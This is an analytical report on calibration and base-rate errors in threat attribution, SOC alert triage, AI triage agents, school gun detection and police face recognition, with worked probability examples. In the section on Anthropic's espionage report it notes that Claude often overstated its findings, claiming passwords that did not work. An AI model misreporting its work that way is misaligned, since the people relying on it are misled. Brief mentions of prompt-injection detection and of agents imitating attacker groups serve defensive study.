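The studies that do measure confidence give models the easier task of finding the attacker's name in a report that usually states it. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, on 86 groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 each named one group per report and were right 87% to 89% of the time.

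Mezzi and colleagues also calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each name by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigned to the name's fragments. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16. Adding worked examples to the prompt left it almost unchanged, at 0.17. Further training on part of the corpus (fine-tuning) raised the error to 0.25 and cut accuracy from 87% to 68%.

Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident, but the figures for group names suggest a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence. A model that is right 87% of the time and never underconfident can have an ECE of at most 0.13, which it reaches if it always gives 100% confidence. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.16, so it must have been underconfident about some names if both figures come from the same answers. Multiplying the probabilities of a name's fragments may be part of the reason. If a name has five fragments and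 the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the product is only 0.77.

Qian ran newer models on the same corpus and got results that look far worse. The models listed every group, vulnerability and attack technique they found and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. Their average confidence was mostly 80 to 90 or more, but only 5% to 32% of the items were correct. In US intelligence terminology, a 90% probability is "very likely". ECE was 0.53 to 0.94 for the two low-cost models and 0.63 to 0.94 for a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

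Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the task and the scoring. Mezzi and colleagues wanted one group per report, whereas Qian counted every name a model returned. The two low-cost models found 96% and 98% of the groups in the answer key, but only 34% and 28% of the names they listed were correct. When Qian told the models to return only the main group, their F1 scores for group names (which combine precision and recall) rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and from 0.64 to 0.80.

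Qian also examined why items counted as wrong, using a sample of 360 errors that other language models had labelled. When the sample was weighted to represent all errors, about 66% were names or terms that the report mentioned only as background, such as another group whose earlier campaign was cited for comparison. The models often failed to distinguish the groups a report blamed from those it merely mentioned. A further 20% of errors were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, which lists only the main items. Just 1.2% had no basis in the text.

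The strict answer key explains only part of the miscalibration. When Qian rescored the sample with the new labels, confidence measured by agreement between repeated runs became better calibrated in five of six combinations of model and item type. In one case, its expected calibration error fell from 0.62 to 0.38. But the models' self-reported confidence stayed far too high.

Agreement also ranked answers better than self-report in five of the six combinations, all except group names from GLM-5.3-Flash. For group names, counting how often the name appeared in the report worked better than either method, as reports tend to repeat the name of their main subject. Keeping the 30% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's group names with the highest counts raised precision by 37 percentage points, compared with 18 for agreement and 4 for self-report.

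A ranking that works on average can still fail at the top, where a team would be most tempted to accept names without review. Among group names ranked by agreement, 11 of the top 13 were wrong.

All of these signals failed when the text itself contained false statements. Qian added a false sentence to each of 45 reports, and the models linked a planted vulnerability to the attack in nearly every case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also accepted a planted organisation as responsible in 33 cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 43. Their average confidence in the false items was 98 and 86 respectively, about the same as for true ones, and repeated runs reproduced the false items 89% of the time. Even when the added sentence said that the vulnerability had nothing to do with the case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash linked it to the attack in 12 of 45 reports. Qian did not run this test on the flagship model.

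A program that extracts names should follow the report, so accepting a false sentence is not always an extraction error. But the result can mislead if someone treats it as a finding about the attack. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that a report attributes an attack to group X, and reports of this kind are right 70% of the time. The probability that X is responsible is then about 67% (0.95 × 0.70), ignoring the small chance that X is responsible but the report names someone else. An extractor can be perfectly calibrated at 95% and still leave out most of the uncertainty about the attacker's identity.

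### Why groups look alike

Inferring an attacker from evidence is harder because many groups use the same methods. Rani and Shukla describe two cases in which AURA confused groups from the same country. It named the Russian group APT29 when the published answer was APT28, and the North Korean group Kimsuky when the answer was Lazarus. It ranked the correct group second both times. Its explanation for choosing Kimsuky cited phishing, communication over common web protocols and South Korean targets, all of which also fit Lazarus. AURA gave more weight to web addresses that imitated a popular South Korean email provider, which led it to the wrong group.

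A calculation shows why such mistakes are common. Suppose a catalogue has 150 equally likely groups, and an attack has five independent features, each three times as probable in an attack by Kimsuky or Lazarus as in one by any other group. Together, the five features make Kimsuky and Lazarus each 243 (3⁵) times as likely to be responsible as any of the other 148 groups. Kimsuky and Lazarus then have a probability of 38% each, and the other groups share 23%.

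A calibrated system would report 38% each for Kimsuky and Lazarus. If it had to name one group, it would be wrong 62% of the time, but it could say with 77% probability that the attacker was one of the two. If both groups work for the same country and none of the others do, the probability for that country is also 77%. This is one reason top-two and country-level scores are higher than top-one scores. More evidence of the same kind would not help to choose between Kimsuky and Lazarus, because features that both groups share have a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

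Features that separate similar groups are hard to measure. In the subset of reports that Suarez-Roman and colleagues used to study attackers, 55% of the named groups appeared only once, and a single report is not enough to estimate how often a group uses a particular tool.

### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

Attackers can also deliberately make their malware resemble another group's. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' website, the stadium's wireless network and other systems. Within days, security companies pointed out similarities to tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

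The most specific clue was in the program's Rich header, a hidden record in which Microsoft's development software lists the tools used to build it. The header in one sample exactly matched the header in malware from Lazarus. Programs by unrelated authors are unlikely to have identical headers by chance, so the match looked like very strong evidence that North Korea was responsible.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the header listed a much older version of the development software than the one that had produced the program's code. Someone had apparently copied the header from a Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. An indictment does not prove guilt, but few researchers now blame North Korea.

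The mistake concerns the alternative proposition in the likelihood ratio. If another group was responsible, the matching header could have arisen by chance or by copying:

P(match if another group did it) ≈ P(chance match) + P(copied header)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lazarus's own malware always has this header and that an unrelated program has it by chance once in 100,000 cases. An analyst who considers only chance matches gets a likelihood ratio of 100,000. If 150 groups were equally likely before the header was considered, the probability that Lazarus was responsible is now more than 99.8%. But if other groups plant this header in 1% of their attacks, the likelihood ratio falls to about 100 and the probability to about 40%.

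The possibility of forgery therefore limits how strongly a trace can support an attribution. If rivals fake a trace with probability q, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/q, however rare the trace is by chance. Finding a rarer trace does not raise this limit, and the most distinctive traces may be the most attractive to fake because analysts trust them. Evidence that is hard to copy helps, as does checking for signs of copying. After Kaspersky's discovery, the header mainly showed that the author had access to a Lazarus program, as did many people outside the group.

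An AI system might not have the information to make that check. AURA, for example, works from a list of features extracted from a report. An entry such as "header matches Lazarus malware" would include the misleading clue but not the code that contradicts it. AURA's search could also return several early articles that repeated the clue.

### Imitation by AI agents

AI may make this kind of deception easier. *Synthetic APTs* tested agents whose instructions included a group's public profile. It reports that in the 10 of its 20 experiments where the agents got deep into a simulated network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used also appeared in that profile.

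The study argues that such attacks could pass for the real group's, but it did not test whether any analyst or model could name the attacker. Precision also does not show whether the attacks matched the assigned group better than other groups. Many profiles include common techniques such as network scanning and password guessing, so an attack that mostly uses them would match several groups quite well. The experiments used only one attacking model and five groups. They make successful imitation more plausible, but they do not provide a value for q, which depends on how often real attackers try it.

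### Low overlap and independent attributions

When two security vendors blame the same group, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suarez-Roman and colleagues compared what vendors had published about the groups they track, including target countries, industries, motives and techniques. They measured overlap as the number of details two vendors shared divided by the number of distinct details either had published. The average overlap was 23.4% among the 30 vendors with the most reports and 1.3% among all vendors, though some pairs overlapped by more than 75%.

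Bouwman and colleagues found even less overlap between their two expensive vendors. For 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, they compared the indicators each had published, meaning the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints linked to attacks. Only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both collections, depending on the type, even under a generous matching rule that treated an indicator as valid for 360 days.

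These figures suggest that vendors mostly do not copy one another's lists of indicators, which record where each vendor saw an attack. They do not show that vendors attribute attacks independently, because an attribution also depends on the reasoning that connects the attack to a group. Agreement among vendors on a culprit is therefore not necessarily strong evidence.

Suppose vendor A investigates an attack on a bank and vendor B investigates an attack on a ministry. The attackers used different addresses and files, so the two reports share no indicators. But both vendors blame group X because they found a type of malware that a third company once linked to X. If that link is wrong, both attributions are wrong.

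When both vendors rely entirely on the same link, the second attribution adds nothing to the first, as with the two alert rules that read the same log lines. The overlap in indicators would be zero whether the vendors shared the link or each established it separately, so it cannot show whether the attributions are independent.

Low overlap could also arise because vendors have different customers and so see different victims, or because two vendors are following different attackers under what researchers take to be one name. Bouwman and colleagues used a public list to match the vendors' names for groups, and any mistake in that list would reduce the measured overlap. In the study by Suarez-Roman and colleagues, an alias that their rule failed to merge would make two vendors seem to track different groups. If the names do not refer to the same people, vendors that appear to agree on a culprit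 may not actually agree.

High overlap would be equally hard to interpret. Two vendors may list the same address because one copied it, or because both investigated the same server. The few indicators that Bouwman and colleagues found in both collections appeared in the second vendor's collection about a month later on average, which could reflect either copying or slower discovery.

A better test would compare the vendors' mistakes in cases where other evidence later identified the culprit. Suppose each of two vendors is wrong in 20% of such cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4%. If both are wrong in 15%, the correlation between their errors is (0.15 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.7. Difficult cases could produce that correlation without copying, but the second vendor's agreement would still add much less than an independent opinion. Estimating the correlation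 would take dozens of solved cases that both vendors had judged before the answer became public.

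## Records of threat detectors in use

The 99% in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is one lead analyst's estimate of how many of a SOC's alarms are false. The researchers surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, but did not count alarms themselves. One survey respondent gave a similar figure, 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in every 200.

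In the interviews, analysts also used "false positive" for two kinds of event. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly finds what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, many alarms correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers. The line between the two is not always clear. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Every sale set off a rule that looks for those words because they are also a command for deleting data.

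As with failed attacks, a score of 0.95 may be accurate as the probability that the activity the rule describes occurred, but far too high as the probability of an intrusion.

At the US supercomputing centre described earlier, benign triggers made up 49% of alerts. Yang and colleagues traced 2.7 million of these alerts, raised over about 20 months, to outside companies testing the centre's security with its permission. Another 2.5 million or so were only notices that the monitoring program had failed to log something.

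### AI triage in working SOCs

Few independent researchers have studied AI triage on live alerts. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI agent they built for the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. The agent searches logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report, and a human analyst makes the final decision. The agent ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets and agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%).

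| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose another verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 benign, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 benign, 1 uncertain |

Most of the disagreement came from tickets that the agent labeled uncertain and the analysts closed as benign. In 15 of those 26 cases, the same rule had fired because someone was using a tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up tunnels, but the agent had no tool that provided this information. Banstola and colleagues call this a missing prior rather than a failure of reasoning.

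The agent labelled seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". One was a clear mistake, in which the agent reported a known malware sample as being on the computer when the alert had only linked to it as background. The other six were judgement calls, such as how to classify hostile traffic that the firewall had already blocked.

These figures measure how often analysts agreed with the agent, not how often it was right. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its draft before deciding, so their verdicts were not independent of it. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts, but if one was wrong, the record would not show the missed attack. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Anyone who later trains or tests a system on those reports will be using data that overstates how certain the investigations were.

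Elastic, which sells security software, compared its agents' verdicts with analysts' reasons for closing cases in its own SOC. They matched about 60% of the time at first and 92% after the company gave the agents more context, including details about users and a record of how analysts had closed cases from the same rule in the past 30 days. That record provides the kind of local base rate that the university's agent lacked.

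It also makes high agreement easier to reach without a good investigation. In Elastic's example, a rule has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss both real threats. Elastic has since added a button that lets analysts accept the AI verdict and close the case in one click. Agreement may rise further simply because agreeing is now quicker than disagreeing.

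### What vendors count as success

Vendors' figures often leave out missed attacks. Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage and presents this as a measure of accuracy. If it means that 99.93% of closed alerts were harmless, a system could match it by closing every alert, as long as fewer than 7 in 10,000 were attacks. Intezer's *AI SOC Agent* says that the company escalates less than 2% of alerts. This rate shows how much work is left for analysts but not how many attacks were missed, since a system that closed every alert would have a rate of zero.

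One vendor did look for its misses. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system used at the security company Sophos, where two of them work. The system, a classifier rather than a language model, estimates the probability that analysts would investigate a new alert, based on how they handled similar ones, and closes the alert if that probability is too low. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

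To estimate how many of these closures were wrong, the system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The resulting false-negative rate was 1.36%. This could be a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, which would mean about 5,700 wrong closures if such alerts were as common as in the study's main dataset (13%). It could also be a share of all closed alerts, which would mean about 26,000. Turcotte and colleagues say the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also raised other alerts that the system handled correctly.

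This result is much better than the one in Canale's simulation, where language models closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The two are hard to compare, though, because Sophos treats the analysts' decisions as correct. An attack that would have fooled the analyst reviewing the sample does not count as a miss.

### Attacks missing from the record

Sampling closed alerts takes a lot of work when successful attacks are very rare. At the supercomputing centre, about 1 alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. If the rate were the same among closed alerts, a reviewer would have to check about 39,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one from a successful attack.

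Sampling also cannot find attacks that never raised an alert. The centre's network monitor missed 4 of the 11 recorded attacks. Users noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the remaining two. In three of the four, the intruder had only stolen a little data or sent a few phishing emails. Similar attacks that nobody noticed would be missing from the records, so the monitor's true miss rate is probably higher than 4 in 11.

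The labels can be wrong in the other direction too. Yang and colleagues eventually found that the centre's most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the defences and had not documented. A detector that classified this traffic as hostile would have matched the label but been wrong.

Security staff seem increasingly aware of the problem. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that as they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied too much on the models.

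### How false alarms affect the person checking

Axelsson's argument that false alarms wear down human attention relied on studies from other fields. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect in computer security. Its 52 volunteers came mostly from computing courses and mailing lists at a US university. They played junior analysts judging "impossible travel" alarms, which are raised when one user logs in from two distant cities too quickly to have travelled between them. Most of the false alarms had an ordinary cause, such as a virtual private network that makes a user appear to be elsewhere.

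After excluding one participant, the researchers compared two groups. Each participant judged 50 alarms. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. This "false-alarm rate" is the share of alarms that are false, not the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. No participant learned how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
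|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were real attacks (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in real attacks caught was not statistically significant, but the second group had only seven real attacks, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The differences in precision and time were significant.

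The lower base rate of real attacks can by itself explain the second group's lower precision, so the drop does not show that people judged individual alarms less well. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real attacks with a precision of 80%, which implies that they also escalated roughly 20% of false alarms. At those rates, someone who faced 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5.5 of the attacks and 8.4 of the false alarms, for a precision of 39%, close to the second group's average of 42%. Both groups made the right decision about 75% of the time.

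The second group spent about 21 seconds on each alarm, compared with 16 in the first, which is better evidence of a change in behaviour. One participant in the second group said that few alarms had clearly needed escalating, but that they had escalated many more to avoid missing a threat. To keep precision at 80%, the group would have had to become much stricter as attacks became rarer, and it apparently did not. The participants were mostly novices who worked for less than an hour, so experienced analysts might adapt better.

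The detector in this experiment gave no confidence figures, but the results help to show what a badly calibrated detector could do. Suppose a checker performs at the first group's average, so that an alarm that looks hostile to the checker has a likelihood ratio of about 4 and one that looks harmless has a ratio of about 0.27. Suppose also that the detector labels every alarm "90% likely" when only 14% are real.

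| How the alarm looks to the checker | Correct probability of attack | Probability if the checker trusts the 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 39% | 97% |
| Harmless | 4% | 71% |

A checker who accepts the 90% should escalate even the alarms that look harmless, so the human check no longer filters anything. Earlier research cited in the experiment found that people who know how often an alarm system is right tend to obey it about that often, but that when they cannot check individual alarms, they tend towards obeying all of them or ignoring all of them.

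### A snack bag flagged as a gun

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in video from more than 7,000 security cameras in 165 schools. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. According to a later lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

Several people were supposed to check the alert before any police response, and the official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows where the process failed:

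| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Omnilert's staff had also looked at the images and passed them on. The three officials then reached the right answer within two minutes, but the principal acted on the original alert. The students say in their lawsuit that officers arrived with guns drawn, made four teenagers kneel, and handcuffed and searched them.

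Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that users who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation notice (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilert?*). Investigators also found that the schools' procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to police as active threats. The software had reacted to the student's hand movements and to the object's position and reflections, not just to the bag. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had worked as designed (Baltimore Sun, 2025).

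The system relies heavily on human checks. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than 4 police calls. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

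One mistaken alert at 90% cannot show that the software is miscalibrated. But if police calls are a fair guide to real guns, the totals imply that calibrated software could give scores of 90% or more to at most about 1.1% of the forwarded alerts. Checking this would require the scores of all the alerts.

Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the students filed their complaint on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the school system, the county and others. In another suit against Omnilert, a student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 says that the system was running but did not detect the gunman's weapon. No court has yet established these allegations. Lowering the software's threshold might catch more guns, but it would also send more false alarms through the same human checks.

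### Face searches and wrongful arrests

Police face recognition usually starts with a photograph of an unknown person and searches a database for similar faces, so it has the same problem with chance matches as the fingerprint search that led to Brandon Mayfield. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Michigan State Police had compared an image from the shop's security video with a collection of 49 million photographs, and the search returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. If one photograph in a million showed an innocent lookalike (an invented figure), the collection would contain 49 lookalikes.

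The human check added little independent evidence. Detectives showed six photographs to a security contractor for the shop, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the theft only on the same video. Williams was in the line-up because software had found that he resembled the man in that video, so a person was likely to see the resemblance too. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

An eyewitness can make the same mistake as a face search. In February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search produced her photograph and the victim chose it from a line-up. A line-up normally tests whether a witness can tell a suspect from other people, but it is a much weaker test when a search of millions of faces has selected the suspect for looking like the culprit.

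Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said in 2020 that the face recognition software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. His rough estimate implies a precision of about 4% before any human check. Under a settlement with Williams in June 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that followed directly from one. They also agreed to review cases back to 2017.

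By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistaken arrests went undiscovered. Williams and Woodruff could show that police had the wrong person, but a suspect with a weak alibi or a criminal record might find that much harder.

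### An attribution by an AI company

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, and it attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

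People seem to have made the attribution with help from a model. Anthropic presented it as its own assessment and said that its threat intelligence team had used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but did not say how much the attribution depended on that analysis. In the same report, Anthropic noted that Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

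Anthropic described the stages of the attack in some detail but published little about why it blamed China. Security researchers criticised the report for containing no indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that others could compare with their own logs. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have seen more evidence. A day after publication, it corrected a claim that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. The revised text said they had made thousands of requests, often several per second, but added no evidence about who was responsible.

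Anthropic had an unusual advantage because it could see the instructions that the attackers gave its model. Such records are strong evidence of what the attackers did, but may be much weaker evidence of who employed them. "High confidence" is not a probability under US intelligence standards. Anthropic gave neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly its evidence favours a state-sponsored group over, say, a criminal group from the same country.

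## Trials of ways to correct miscalibrated judgements

If a confidence figure is wrong only because attacks are rarer in deployment than in the training data, a single multiplication corrects it. Correcting other errors requires labelled cases, a second model or a person. Security researchers have tried several of these remedies, mostly on stored data rather than live alerts.

### Adjusting to the real base rate

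The correction multiplies the old odds by the change in the prior odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose half the cases in a detector's training data were attacks, and the detector gives an alert a calibrated 95% probability of being an attack, or odds of 19 to 1. It now runs where one alert in a thousand is an attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The alert's odds of being an attack are then 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

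Correcting a detector's miscalibrated judgements does not require retraining it. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the example of a bank that moves its fraud detector to a new type of credit card. The bank may have seen too few frauds on the new card to train a new detector, but enough to estimate how common fraud is.

A labelled sample can also supply the correction. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a medical study, adds one constant to the log odds of every score, chosen so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in the sample. This multiplies all the odds by the same factor, as the formula does. The sample has to be large if attacks are rare. If 5,000 labelled alerts include five attacks, the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 0.23%, and the corrected figure for the 95% alert between 0.6% and 4%.

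The formula is correct only if attacks and harmless events each look the same in both settings and only their mix changes. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls this label shift. In security, the appearance of both attacks and harmless events can change. The 95% score above reflects an LR of 19. If a new remote-support program doubles the share of harmless events that score this high, the LR falls to 9.5 and the correct probability is 0.9%. If attackers also learn to avoid scoring this high half the time, the probability falls to 0.5%, about a quarter of what the formula gives.

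A malware classifier's performance can decline quickly. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android malware classifier trained on a year of data. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

Even a correct probability of 1.9% can mislead a reader. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns that users may dismiss a suspicious case if they see only a single-digit percentage, and recommends showing a rank instead. A SOC could show that 1.9% is about 19 times the average for its queue.

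In security, the evidence for this correction is mainly mathematical. Chudasama and colleagues used the same arithmetic to project their classifier's precision at low base rates, but did not check this estimate against a live queue.

### Recalibrating scores with labelled cases

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme. It converts each score to log odds, divides by a number T (the "temperature") and converts the result back to a probability. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) specifies that T should be chosen using labelled cases kept out of training. The usual method is to try different values and keep the one that gives the lowest error on those cases. With T = 2, for example, a score of 95% becomes 81% and 99% becomes 91%.

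A score of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, because its log odds are zero. Temperature scaling therefore cannot turn 95% into 1.9%, and a detector that needs both corrections also needs the base-rate formula. Platt scaling, a related method, rescales the log odds and adds a constant, so it can make both corrections at once.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled cases by score and finds the share of attacks at each level. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the one below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises. Here is an invented example:

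| Original score | Labelled alerts | Attacks | Share of attacks | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps scores in the right order, but it is more prone to overfitting. This problem is worse when attacks are rare. If the highest-scoring labelled case is an attack, the method assigns a probability of 100% to every later alert that scores at least as high. A single harmless alert among them would then receive an infinite penalty under Cllr, the forensic score. A team could label extra attacks to make the estimates more stable, then use the base-rate formula to correct for the higher share of attacks in the sample.

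The best correction method depends on how the model's scores are distributed. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared several methods on data about customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression was best for four of five models, while temperature scaling failed on scores that clustered at two extremes. These results come from only one dataset, which was not about security.

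Neither method can fix poor ranking. In the table, alerts scored at 0.7 were more dangerous than those scored at 0.8, but isotonic regression could only give both groups the same score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the general point that a correction that preserves the order of the scores does not fix ranking errors.

In the security benchmark *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. They tried every threshold for the three detectors they trained themselves, and none gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security from public sources. Even at the best threshold, the average false-positive rate was between 23% and 28%, depending on the detector. Recalibration would not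 have helped, because any threshold on recalibrated scores separates the cases in the same way as some threshold on the original scores.

Recalibration also inherits any errors in the labels, because it adjusts the scores to match them. Chudasama and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their classifier, although its "clean" labels were unverified. Fitting scores to such labels may not make the scores more accurate.

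### Training a second model to judge the first

The probability of the final word is a poor measure of confidence in language models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes its verdict, so that probability is close to 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong.

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct miscalibration at the security company CrowdStrike. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reason about alerts from Windows computers and label them malicious or benign. They trained a second copy of the same base model as a calibrator, which reads the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". They used the relative probability of those two words as the confidence figure.

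The data came from a real SOC and was labelled by human analysts. The researchers trained on eight weeks of alerts, used the next two weeks to set the confidence thresholds, and tested on the final week, which had 42,686 alerts. The analysts said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were harmless, and prioritising alerts if 99% of those prioritised were malicious. The researchers set the thresholds to meet these targets.

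The first model's verdicts were right 82.6% of the time in the test week. The table compares the full system's high-confidence verdicts with those of a model trained to give a label without reasoning.

| Test week | Label only | Reasoning and calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed (recall) | 21.8% | 64.8% |
| Closed alerts that were harmless (precision) | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Malicious alerts prioritised (recall) | 34.7% | 53.0% |
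| Prioritised alerts that were malicious (precision) | 98.3% | 98.9% |

Recall therefore rose by 43.0 points for harmless alerts and 18.3 points for malicious ones. The gain for malicious alerts is more convincing because precision did not fall. The gain for harmless alerts came with many more mistakes, as 9.2% of the alerts the full system closed were malicious, compared with 1.7% for the simpler model.

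Results for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 61% of them were malicious. If that share holds for the whole week, the full system would close about 253 harmless and 26 malicious alerts out of every 1,000, and the simpler model would close about 85 harmless and 1 or 2 malicious ones. Compared with the simpler model, the full system would close about one additional malicious alert for every seven additional harmless ones.

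In a SOC where only one alert in a hundred was malicious, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed alerts were malicious. But only about 37% of prioritised alerts would be malicious, instead of 99%.

The test used data from a later period than the training data, which is a strength, but it covered only a week. Precision on closed alerts fell by 7 points almost at once, from 98.0% in the two weeks used to set thresholds. Khanna and colleagues recommend monitoring and regular recalibration.

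They also replaced the trained calibrator with an untrained model doing the same job. Its confidence was nearly always close to 0.73, so no threshold could pick out reliable verdicts, and high-confidence recall for harmless alerts fell to zero. This shows that the training was necessary for that kind of judge, but other signals, such as agreement between repeated runs, might still work.

The calibrator mainly improves the ranking of verdicts. The reported results are precision and recall at chosen thresholds, so they don't show whether verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The researchers balanced the calibrator's training data equally between its two answers, whereas about 83% of the first model's verdicts were correct. Its raw output therefore probably understates the probability that a verdict is correct, and the base-rate formula could correct this.

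### Declining to answer

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing which cases to pass on so that automated mistakes stay below a target rate. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, applies it to labelling attack alerts with techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. With a target of 5% and 200 labelled alerts, it works as follows:

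1. For each labelled alert, take the probability that the model gave to the correct technique and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model found the right answer surprising.
2. Sort the 200 results from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the cut-off. About 95% of correct answers fall within it.
3. For a new alert, list every technique whose result is within the cut-off.
4. If the list has exactly one technique, apply that label automatically. Otherwise, send the alert to an analyst.

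The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of attack alerts will receive a wrong automated label. The average is over all attack alerts, including those that go to analysts, and over the possible choices of the 200 labelled alerts. The error rate among automated labels can therefore be higher than 5%. A system that automated 10% of attack alerts and got half of them wrong would meet the target, as would one that automated nothing.

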